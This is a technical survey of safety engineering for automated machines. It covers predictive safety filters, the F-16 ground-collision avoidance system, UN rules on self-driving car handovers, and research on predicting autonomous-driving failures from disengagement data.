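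The table shows both checks for a car that starts 100 metres from the obstacle and holds its speed.

| Time | Distance left | Two-second check, no terminal condition | Four-second check, ending at a standstill | Distance left minus stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | passes | passes | 60 m |
| 2 s | 60 m | passes | passes | 20 m |
| 3 s | 40 m | passes | passes | 0 m |
| 3.25 s | 35 m | passes | fails | −5 m |
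| 3.75 s | 25 m | fails | fails | −15 m |

The car can hold its speed for three seconds before the four-second check fails. The two-second check fails only after 3.5 seconds, half a second after the last chance to stop.

A longer horizon alone wouldn't solve the problem. At 30 m/s the car needs six seconds and 90 metres to stop. A four-second check with no terminal condition would pass with an obstacle 85 metres ahead, because the car covers only 80 metres in four seconds of full braking. With the terminal condition, the check fails even on an empty road, because the car can't stop in four seconds. The terminal condition therefore makes a horizon that is too short cause false alarms instead of missed crashes.

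The horizon must be slightly longer than the stopping time for the filter to let the AI hold its speed. A plan that stops the car from 20 m/s in exactly four seconds has to begin with full braking. To approve one more 0.1-second step at 20 m/s, the filter needs a horizon of 4.1 seconds and 42 metres of clear road. With that horizon, it lets the AI continue until 40 metres remain, then brakes.

The last column of the table behaves like the health indicators of batteries and engines. It has a known limit, zero, and at constant speed it falls by 20 metres per second, so 60 metres gives a lead time of three seconds. A driver who takes four seconds to respond would begin to brake one second too late, and would need the warning when the obstacle was still 120 metres away.

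The filter can account for fog in the same way if it is given the position where the fog begins. The car that was doing 100 km/h with a fog bank 280 metres ahead needs 77 metres to stop at 5 m/s². If a weather service supplies the fog's position, 7.3 seconds remain before the car can no longer stop in clear air. If the car's own cameras first detect the fog at 140 metres, 2.3 seconds remain. If they don't detect it at all, the check keeps passing until the car reaches the fog, because the filter plans with the state and obstacles that the rest of the system reports.

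### What a failed check means

When the check fails, the filter has found no plan of *N* steps that meets the constraints and ends in the terminal set. This does not predict that the AI is about to make a mistake. The three seconds in the example assume that the car holds its speed, but the AI might have braked after one second. The check can also pass comfortably when the AI is about to steer into a wall, because a safe alternative exists and the filter will use it. Forecasting what the AI will probably do would require statistics about its behaviour.

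A failed check does not always mean that the machine can no longer be kept safe. If the next lane is free, the car may be able to steer round an obstacle at 35 metres, but a filter that models only braking will never find that plan. The terminal set may also leave out safe states, and the solver may fail to find a plan that exists. With the 2018 procedure, up to *N* − 1 steps of the last good plan remain when the full check fails, so an operator could treat the failure as the start of a countdown.

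A pass-or-fail check also doesn't show how close the machine is to the limit. To calculate a margin, Wiltz and colleagues find the machine's smallest distance from violating a constraint during each possible escape, then take the largest of these distances. As long as the margin is positive, a safe escape exists, and an operator can watch whether the margin is shrinking.

### Wrong models and disturbances

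No model is exact, so the first step of the proof never holds perfectly. Suppose the car's brakes deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s², depending on the road. The filter has to plan for 4 m/s². The stopping distance becomes 50 metres, and the car that starts 100 metres from the obstacle has 2.5 seconds before it must brake, instead of three. The filter will brake half a second earlier than necessary on most roads. It will brake far too late on ice, where the brakes might deliver only 1 m/s², which is outside the range it planned for.

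Robust filters extend this idea to errors that accumulate along a plan. The engineers set a limit on how wrong the model can be at each step. The true state must then lie inside a tube around the planned path, and the tube widens with every step. To keep the whole tube within the constraints, the filter holds the planned path further and further away from them. Wabersich and Zeilinger reduce the permitted range at planned step *i* by the fraction

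$$\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}$$

*ε* is the reduction after one step, and *ρ* describes how quickly feedback can correct a deviation (smaller values mean faster correction). The paper proves that for any positive *ε* there is a level of model error below which the machine stays within its constraints at all times, with a probability that the engineers choose, provided the filter has a solution at the start.

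In the pendulum test, *ρ* was 0.99 and *ε* was 0.02, so the terminal set at the end of the 20-step plan was 38% smaller than without the correction. At 58 steps the reduction would exceed 100%, so no plan could meet the constraints. Looking further ahead with an inaccurate model can therefore make the filter useless, even though a longer horizon seemed necessary in the car example.

The pendulum had to swing up from hanging to upright without passing upright by more than five degrees. The learning program controlling it started with data only from around the hanging position. The program broke the limits without the filter but never with it. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the test used a single simulated device with two state variables, and Wabersich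 and Zeilinger had chosen *ε* and *ρ* by simulation.

*Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that learns the model while the machine runs. It starts with a wide safety margin and narrows it as data come in. Its guarantee is weaker because it covers only the next step, and only if the filter's problem has a solution.

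Even when the model is good, a filter with wide margins rejects some harmless commands. These rejections are in effect false alarms, and they make the AI perform worse. Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, trace much of this excess caution to the feedback rule that corrects deviations from the plan. Their filter allows a narrower tube around the plan because it chooses the rule anew each time it plans, whereas earlier robust filters fixed it in advance.

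Leeman and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated object with a position, a speed and random disturbances of limited size. It could guarantee safety from nearly every state where any controller could, and from far more states than the earlier filter. Its largest corrections to the incoming commands were also smaller than the earlier filter's. But each calculation took 65.7 milliseconds on average, compared with 4.8 for the earlier filter, so the new filter would be too slow for a robot arm that needs a new command every 5 milliseconds. They therefore built a second version that does the planning beforehand and only checks whether the next state will fall inside a stored safe set. This takes 0.031 milliseconds, but the stored set is smaller, so the filter may step in more often.

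### When no safe plan exists

Suppose a crate falls off a lorry and lands 35 metres in front of the car. No plan meets the constraints, so the basic filter has no solution and produces no command. The car should still brake, because hitting the crate at 7 m/s is much better than hitting it at 20 m/s.

A common remedy is to soften the constraints, allowing the filter to violate them so that the problem always has a solution. The filter first finds the smallest possible total violation, then chooses the input closest to the AI's that keeps to that minimum. Wabersich and Zeilinger point out in their 2021 paper that this may not bring the machine back to safety. For example, a plan might violate a constraint slightly at its fifth step. One step later, the same violation is at the fourth step of the new plan, and nothing in the calculation forces the total to shrink.

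Their predictive barrier function changes this with two additions. Let *c*(*x*) ≤ 0 be the original constraint. The filter now requires a margin Δ<sub>*i*</sub> that grows with each planned step, and allows a violation *ξ*<sub>*i*</sub> of that stricter limit:

$$c(x_i) \le -\Delta_i + \xi_i$$

In the car simulation, the required margin grew by 0.004 with each step of the plan. A state that was fifth in the old plan is fourth in the new one, so its required margin is 0.004 smaller and any violation of it shrinks by up to 0.004.

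The second addition deals with plans that can't reach the terminal set. It is a control barrier function, a measure of how far the machine is outside a safe set, chosen so that some permitted input always reduces it. The filter applies this function to the last planned state. The predictive barrier function is the smallest possible weighted total of all the violations:

$$h(x) = \min\Big(\alpha\,\xi_N + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \lVert \xi_i \rVert\Big)$$

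It is zero if some plan meets all the stricter constraints. Otherwise it is positive, and Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that it falls at every step if the weight *α* is large enough and the machine starts close enough to safety.

They simulated a car with a target speed of 5 m/s that had strayed more than the permitted two metres from the centre of its path, or was pointing too far away from it. In all the runs they show, the car returned to the safe set. The proof holds only if there are no further disturbances, and it doesn't limit the damage on the way back. Being two and a half metres from the centre line may be harmless on an empty road, but it could cause a fatal crash if a lorry is alongside.

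As a warning, the barrier function is most useful for grading how serious a danger is. It measures the violation itself, and engineers can calculate it for the state that the AI's next command would produce. The size of the filter's correction is a poor guide, because a large correction may prevent only a minor violation. But the barrier function stays at zero as long as a safe plan with the stricter margins exists, so unlike the car's shrinking stopping margin, it can't show that the machine is approaching the limit.

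### When the solver finds no plan

For a robot arm, the equations of motion are complicated and the controller may have only a few milliseconds to solve them. Fontanari and colleagues use a solver that makes a single round of improvements at each step and can return an unusable plan even when a good one exists. They also have to approximate the arm's safe set with a neural network, so the set may not be invariant and recursive feasibility is no longer certain.

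Their remedy is to solve many versions of the problem in parallel. With a horizon of 35 steps, one version requires the arm to be in the safe set at step 1, another at step 2, and so on. The controller simulates each solution to check that it meets the constraints, then uses the one that reaches a safe state furthest in the future. If none is usable, it follows the previous plan and counts down to that plan's safe state. Before the countdown runs out, it abandons the task and calculates a way to bring the arm to rest.

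Fontanari and colleagues simulated each controller 500 times on a three-joint arm whose target lay very close to the limit of one joint. Raising the safety margin, which shrinks the approximate safe set, from 2% to 15% reduced the share of runs in which the parallel controller broke a limit from 13.4% to 1.8%. An earlier controller, which solves a single problem with one moving safe-set condition, broke limits about as often at the same margin, but its task completion rate was 4 to 11.6 percentage points lower, depending on the margin. Most of the gain in safety therefore came from the wider margin, and parallel calculation mainly helped the arm finish its tasks.

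The emergency stop was less dependable than the theory requires. At the 2% margin, it failed in 91% of the cases where the parallel controller needed it, and at the 15% margin, it failed in 37%. The simulations included no disturbances and assumed that the computer could compute the stop within 5 milliseconds, which it can't yet do.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a simpler relative of the predictive safety filter, has been in service since 2014 and prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that it combines a digital terrain map with the aircraft's position and velocity to determine whether a crash is imminent. If so, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system waits until the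 last instant, then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

The predictive safety filter searches for a plan, whereas the F-16 system has one preset escape manoeuvre and checks whether it still clears the terrain. Other designs have several. FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, a guide to building such systems, describes a "last man standing" rule, under which the system waits until only one escape remains and then flies it. In the car example, this happens when 40 metres are left. Terrain also suits the method unusually well, because the second step of the proof needs constraints that don't change, and terrain stays fixed while other cars move.

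A single escape manoeuvre is quick to check but doesn't suit every aircraft. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) notes that the roll and pull-up works for fighters because they climb well, but not for transport aircraft, tankers or bombers. Suplisson developed a method for these aircraft that calculates the best escape, including turns around high ground. It could start the escape later or manoeuvre less sharply than a system with five preset manoeuvres in the same situation.

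Auto GCAS takes control because a warning would often reach a pilot who can't use it. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists the causes of these crashes as loss of consciousness under high g-forces, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload. A designer can't plan a takeover time for an unconscious pilot. Fighter Sweep gives the timeline of one such case, in which an instructor called "2 recover!" to a student diving through 12,320 feet at 587 knots, then repeated the call two seconds later at 10,800 feet. Less than two seconds after that, during a third call, Auto GCAS began to pull up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots.

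The timing of the escape is another reason not to hand control to a person. If the system waits until the last moment, a person has no time to respond. An earlier warning would leave time, but fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so many of the warnings would be false. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of such nuisance activations. Pilots can override the system. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) describes the system's aim as flying the aircraft out of danger and then returning control to the pilot.

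Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The US Air Force confirmed to Popular Science that the system had rescued two unconscious pilots, activating at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it. Lockheed Martin doesn't give a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the system pulls up unnecessarily.

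## The motorway car: what the rules require before a handover

Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot at the last moment, but a car that drives itself on the motorway has to return control to a driver who may have been watching a film, so it has to request the handover early. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the timing of that request by law in Europe and many other places. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record.

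The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake within a lane for long periods without driver input. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to an emergency stop.

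### Planned and unplanned events

A transition demand is the regulation's name for a takeover request, the procedure by which the car asks the driver to resume driving. Two kinds of event on the road require one. A planned event, such as reaching the exit where the route leaves the motorway, is known in advance, for example when the driver switches the system on. An unplanned event is "unknown in advance, but assumed as very likely in happening". The regulation's examples of unplanned events are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry.

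A load falling from a lorry is "very likely" in the sense that, over many years, some cars in a whole fleet will certainly meet one. The maker therefore has to prepare the car for such events, but can't know in advance when or where the next one will happen. Similarly, fleet statistics on engine failures can't predict when a particular engine will fail.

In practice, the two kinds differ in where the car gets its information. A map contains every motorway exit, so a car that knows its position can calculate its distance to an exit, however far away it is. The car has to use its sensors to detect a missing lane marking, and can do so only once that stretch of road is within range.

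Some events could count as either planned or unplanned. A road authority usually knows about roadworks days ahead, and a car with a live feed from the authority could anticipate them as it does an exit. Those roadworks would then fit the definition of a planned event, even though the regulation lists road construction as an example of an unplanned one. Fog reported by a weather service is a similar case. But the definitions don't require a maker to give the car such a feed, and a car without one can comply by responding to what its own sensors detect.

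### When the car must ask, and how long it must wait

If the driver does not respond to a transition demand, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a standstill. This is its fallback. The timing rules differ by cause:

| Cause | When the car must issue the demand | When the minimum risk manoeuvre may start |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Early enough for the manoeuvre to stop the car before the event | 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |
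| Unplanned event | On detection | 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |
| Failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation | Immediately on detection | 10 seconds after the demand at the earliest |
| Severe failure of the system or the vehicle | Immediately on detection | Immediately, if necessary |

Severe vehicle failures include loss of power, failed brakes and a sudden loss of tyre pressure. A severe system failure is a very improbable one that affects safe operation, such as the loss of an essential electronic control unit. A single failed sensor qualifies only if something else is also making the system unsafe.

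The demand starts with a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and the car switches off any film or game on its built-in displays. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include a signal the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it, for example because an obstacle blocks the lane.

Once the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, the car switches on its hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². It may brake harder for a very short time, for instance to rouse the driver with a jolt, or if there is a severe failure. It stops wherever the risk is lowest, which could be the hard shoulder or, if the car can't get there, its own lane.

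The driver can end all this by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that the driver's gaze is mainly on the road. The handover can thus be complete before the takeover time, as researchers measure it, is over. Nothing in the ten-second rule sets aside a takeover buffer. (Whether ten seconds is enough for most drivers is a question for experiments.)

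### How far ahead a planned handover must begin

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres per second. If the driver does not respond, the car covers 361 metres in the ten-second wait. It then brakes at 4 m/s², which takes another

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{36.1^2}{2 \times 4} = 163 \text{ m}$$

The car must therefore issue the demand about 524 metres before a planned exit, and it comes to rest 19 seconds later. If the car slows at 1 m/s² during the ten-second wait, it needs only 396 metres. It covers 311 metres during the wait and 85 metres during the manoeuvre.

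The table compares these distances with the forward detection range that Regulation No. 157 requires, which is the distance at which the car's sensors must reliably recognise a target ahead. The distances assume that the car holds its speed during the wait.

| Speed | Ten-second wait | Stopping at 4 m/s² | Total | Required detection range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 46 m |
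| 80 km/h | 222 m | 62 m | 284 m | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 150 m |

The required range is less than a third of the total at every speed. It serves a different purpose, to let the car stop for something in its lane. The regulation bases the figures above 60 km/h on braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres of the range, or about half a second, for the car to react.

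A planned handover doesn't depend on this range, because the car finds the exit on its map. For an unplanned event, the range limits how much warning the car can give. If a car at 130 km/h detects the start of roadworks at 150 metres and holds its speed, it arrives in 4.2 seconds. The driver then has 4.2 seconds instead of ten, and a full ten-second wait would end 211 metres beyond the first cone.

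Makers can fit sensors that reach further than the minimum. But a car travelling at 130 km/h would have to detect a missing lane marking or a flooded stretch of road from more than half a kilometre away to give the driver the full sequence. A message from the road authority or a car in front seems a more promising way to gain the extra seconds.

### What the car has to manage by itself

Since the driver may not respond in time, the car must handle the first seconds of an unplanned event on its own. The regulation explicitly requires an active system to manage every situation, including failures, and to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

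If a lorry sheds its load 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car must immediately brake at 4.3 m/s² or more to stop in time. That is slightly harder than the target for a minimum risk manoeuvre, but still below 5 m/s², the regulation's threshold for an emergency manoeuvre. The car issues the transition demand at the same moment, but the driver's help will mostly matter after the car has stopped, when somebody has to find a way round the load.

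Fog is harder to handle because it doesn't block the lane. The car from the earlier example, travelling at 100 km/h, detects a fog bank 140 metres ahead and issues a demand. If it held its speed, it would enter the fog after five seconds. It would then have to drive through the fog for another five seconds, covering 138 metres, before the minimum risk manoeuvre could start. The manoeuvre couldn't start sooner because fog doesn't count as a severe failure, even if it blinds the cameras.

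The car may not carry on like this, because the regulation also requires it to adapt its speed to the weather and to the distance its sensors can cover. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² from the moment of the demand, it reaches the fog after 7.7 seconds, at about 30 km/h. This gives the driver 2.7 more seconds, and if the car then has to stop, it needs only nine metres at 4 m/s². When an event is unplanned, the car can't detect it from further away, but slowing down gives the driver more time before the car reaches it.

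Under the same rule, the operating envelope shrinks as conditions worsen. By the regulation's figures, a detection range of 60 metres is enough for 80 km/h but not for 100. On a slippery road where the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², a range of 150 metres is enough for at most 88 km/h, even if the car reacts instantly. As mist gradually thickens, the car can slow down in steps and prompt the driver to take over well before it can no longer drive at all.

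When makers declare a detection range, they must also allow for sensor deterioration over the life of the vehicle and show that ageing won't bring the range below the minimum. After each start, the car checks that it has detected at least one object at the declared distance or further. A sensor's range is therefore a health indicator, like a battery's capacity, with a failure threshold fixed by law. The check confirms that the sensor is still good enough but doesn't predict when it will fall below the required standard.

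### The driver's readiness

The car also monitors the driver, because the driver is part of the fallback arrangement. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. To count as available, the driver must have met at least two criteria in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or an input to the controls. Otherwise the car warns the driver, and it issues a transition demand if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds.

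Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h, and the car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds before it issues the demand. If it then waits ten seconds and brakes for nine, it stops 64 seconds after the driver's last sign of alertness, having travelled about 2.1 kilometres. If it detects roadworks in the first 45 seconds, it will hand over to an unconscious driver whom it still classes as available or is still trying to rouse.

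Each car must record the time of every transition demand and the reason for it, such as a planned event, an unplanned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. With enough records, a regulator could work out what share of handovers a map could have predicted. But the required data don't include the distance to the event, so the regulator could not tell how much lead time the driver had.

### Cars approved under No. 157

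Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority granted the first approval in December 2021, for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which could then drive at up to 60 km/h in heavy motorway traffic. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series, also limited to 60 km/h. At the end of that year the authority approved a version of Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h.

The handover is much easier at low speed. Waiting for the driver and then stopping takes 201 metres at 60 km/h and about 351 metres at 95 km/h, compared with 524 metres at the legal maximum. Low speed also makes an unplanned event less dangerous if the driver responds slowly, because a car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 28 metres.

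Regulation No. 157 requires each maker to declare the types of situation in which its car will issue a transition demand, and to submit them with the application for approval. Because the regulation doesn't prescribe one list of triggers for every model, two approved cars can issue the demand in different circumstances.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

Regulation No. 157 is written for cars that always have somebody in the driver's seat. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules that also cover cars without a driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules are a global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, and UN Regulation No. 185, which applies the same technical requirements to vehicle type approval.

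Neither the global technical regulation nor Regulation No. 185 had automatic legal force on adoption. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start bringing all or part of a global technical regulation into its own law, and must explain why in writing if it concludes that it can't. A United Nations treaty notice (2026) started a six-month period for objections to Regulation No. 185 on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

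The new rules divide automated driving features into two classes. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, ADSF-1 features need a fallback user, a person who takes over on request, while ADSF-2 features don't. An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

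The requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition but let the maker decide how. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance under which a vehicle in this condition should have stopped completely and applied its parking brake. In April 2026 the standards body SAE proposed a clarification for vehicles that leave their operational design domain (ODD). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises the proposed wording, under which automated driving features must aim to stop in a safe location and obey the traffic rules while doing so, whether or not they have a fallback user.

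A car without a fallback user doesn't need to allow for takeover time. At 130 km/h, braking at 4 m/s², it could stop in its lane within 163 metres instead of 524. But the middle lane of a motorway is seldom a safe place to stop. If the next lay-by is a kilometre away, the car needs to keep driving competently for about 30 seconds, which is longer than the whole sequence of waiting and braking under No. 157. A driverless car may therefore need an earlier forecast of its ODD boundary than a car with a driver, depending on where it can stop.

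The new rules also give makers more freedom in how they show that a car is safe. The co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the maker's safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation*. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. A maker can use one to fit the lead time to a particular car and its roads, but a safety case is harder for an outsider to check than a fixed ten seconds.

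In autumn 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted several proposals for changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. According to one, the adopted text does not clearly define when a handover initiated by the car begins. Suppose a car tells its user to get ready a minute before the end of its ODD, then asks for the handover ten seconds before the end. The user's time budget is 60 seconds counted from the first message, but ten counted from the second. The proposal would let the car give the early notice without starting the formal procedure.

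Another proposal would require the car to go straight to a mitigated risk condition if there is not enough time for a handover. Under No. 157, the car issues a transition demand when it detects an unplanned event, even if the driver has only four seconds. Under the proposed rule, it would first have to compare the time left with the time the user needs, and keep control if there is too little time left. The car would then need reliable estimates of both times, and the time the user needs depends on what the user is doing.

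The European Commission has presented the drafting group with research on measurements that could give early signs of danger once cars are in use. The researchers used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of people driving their own cars. Distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUROC of 0.832. Such figures depend heavily on how long before the crash the researchers take the measurement, because a car is always close to the vehicle in front just before hitting it.

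## Predicting a self-driving car's failures seconds ahead

A car approved under Regulation No. 157 prompts its driver to take over when it detects an unplanned event, which at 130 km/h may be only four seconds away. A predictor that recognised situations where the car tends to fail might warn the driver sooner. Some researchers train such predictors on records of past failures. Others forecast the car's path and check it against a written rule, such as staying in its lane.

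### Learning where a car departs from human driving

In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) built a simple driving model and a second model to predict its failures. The driving model takes four frames from a roof-mounted camera, along with recent speeds and steering angles, and outputs a speed and a steering angle. The researchers ran it on recordings of human driving and compared its output with what the driver had done. They counted a difference as a failure if it passed a threshold, which ranged from 2 km/h or 5 degrees at the steering wheel under their strictest definition to 5 km/h or 10 degrees under their loosest.

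The failure predictor receives the same kind of input and classifies the scene as safe or hazardous. A scene is hazardous if the driving model fails at any of nine moments, spaced a quarter of a second apart, from the present to two seconds ahead. The lead time can therefore be anywhere from zero to two seconds, and flagging a failure that has already begun also counts as a correct prediction.

The researchers split about 150,000 recorded sequences of driving in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on one part, trained the predictor on another and tested both on the third. A driving model makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data, so a predictor trained on the same part would have learned to underestimate how often the model fails.

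To test the predictor, Hecker and colleagues gave the human a fixed share of the driving and used the predictor to choose which scenes the human drove. They compared this with handing over the same share at regular intervals. The table shows the gain in safety over regular handovers.

| Share of driving by the human | Threshold 2 km/h or 5° | Threshold 3 km/h or 7° | Threshold 5 km/h or 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
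| 10% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 19.0% | 64.7% | 153.7% |
| 40% | 34.9% | 116.2% | 349.9% |

The gain appears to compare how many failures remain under each scheme. On that reading, regular handovers for 25% of the time leave about 75% of the failures, while the predictor's handovers leave about 30% under the loosest definition and 63% under the strictest. Hecker and colleagues suspect that noise in the recorded speeds and angles has too much influence under the strict definition. Their predictor also beat a method that hands over when the driving model is most uncertain about its own output.

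Some of these failures would not have been dangerous. The driving model failed most often at intersections, partly because its input did not include the route. If the human turned left and the model would have gone straight on, the difference counted as a failure even if both were safe. The predictor could therefore score well by learning to recognise intersections, which would be less useful in a car whose driving model is given the route.

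### Learning from test-drive disengagements

A disengagement happens when automated driving ends and control passes to a human. Carmakers record many disengagements on test drives with a safety driver at the wheel. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a predictor on the seconds before disengagements of BMW research cars. They reported more than 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead. Their method treats the car as a black box, so it needs recordings of what the car did but no knowledge of how its software works.

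Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), extends the work to six months of drives on urban roads and highways around Munich, with 2,549 disengagements. In some, the car's safety system ended automated driving because the car had violated a requirement. In others, the safety driver took over because they judged the situation too dangerous or complex.

Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement as a failure sequence and drew an equal number of ten-second sequences at random from uninterrupted driving. Together they contain about 14 hours of driving. He cut them into overlapping three-second samples and gave every sample from a failure sequence the label "failure", however far away the disengagement still was. Neural networks then learned to tell the two kinds of sample apart from three types of input:

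- The car's state consists of its speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turning. On average, the cars began to brake increasingly hard about six seconds before a disengagement.
- The camera input consists of differences between images taken one second apart, which highlight whatever has moved.
- The planned trajectory is the path that the car intends to follow over the next three seconds. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, proposed this input because a car in difficulty may keep changing its plan before its motion changes. In one recording, the car repeatedly planned a lane change to the left and never completed it.

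A combined predictor averages the failure probabilities from the three networks. The table shows the results on sequences Kuhn kept out of training, averaged over the seven seconds up to and including the disengagement.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Car's state | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned trajectories | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

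The combined predictor caught over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) describes an earlier version without the planned trajectories, which was over 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Planned trajectories were more informative than the car's state until about three seconds before the disengagement, when the difficulty began to show in the car's motion.

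Training on real failures made a large difference. Kuhn also tested two methods that don't use them. One compares the car's steering with the output of a separate steering network, and the other measures how much several such networks disagree. They were 57% and 63% accurate on a test where guessing gives 50%.

The seven-second figure comes from the experiment's design. Each sequence is ten seconds long and the predictor needs three seconds of input, so it can't make a prediction any earlier. The predictor also doesn't estimate how much time is left, because a sample from seven seconds before a disengagement has the same label as one from the last moment.

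The combined predictor's accuracy was nearly as high seven seconds ahead as at the end, which suggests that it often recognises a difficult place rather than the approach of a particular failure. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* similarly describes the camera network as detecting generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections. Speed also seems to serve as a clue, since the cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in the uninterrupted sequences, and the network that used only the car's state tended to misjudge slow successes and fast failures. A harder test would compare each disengagement with uneventful drives through the same junction at a similar speed.

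Kuhn expects some disengagements to remain unpredictable, such as those caused by a pedestrian who suddenly appears at the roadside.

### What a disengagement records

Test drivers often take control as a precaution. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a study of the disengagement reports that manufacturers filed in California up to 2020. Test drivers initiated 80% of the disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car enough to wait. Another study Ward cites found one accident for every 178 disengagements.

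Neither figure measures how many disengagements prevented a crash. Once a driver takes over, no one can observe what the car would have done, just as an airline that repairs an engine in time can't observe when it would have failed. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023), a study of Tesla users, found that drivers took over before a manoeuvre out of discomfort or distrust, and that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. One driver described pressing the accelerator during a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic, rather than waiting to see whether the car would accelerate enough by itself.

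According to *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), there was no accepted standard for when a disengagement should happen, and manufacturers did not publish their internal definitions.

A model trained on disengagements may therefore learn to predict when people are nervous. If test drivers come to trust the car, they will disengage it less often at the same junction, even with identical software. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) accept that extrapolating the trend in disengagements per mile is useful for planning, but argue that it is not a suitable basis for safety claims.

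Research from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on distinguishing the reasons for a takeover, rather than on warning earlier than Kuhn's seven seconds. *DRARL* (2025) presents a method that looks for an object whose behaviour could explain the disengagement, such as a vehicle cutting in. In a test on 2,400 frames from casual disengagements, meaning those not caused by a failure of the driving software, the method classified 92.5% correctly. Considering only objects within 20 metres as possible causes raised this to 99.7%. Engineers could use such a method to remove casual disengagements from the training data.

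*BATON* (2026), a benchmark built from everyday driving, treats detecting a takeover and anticipating one as separate tasks, with horizons of one, three and five seconds. A driver brakes, accelerates or steers before the system registers the takeover, so a model with access to those inputs can score well by recognising an override that has already begun. This could inflate results from the last moments before a disengagement, but is unlikely to inflate those from seven seconds before.

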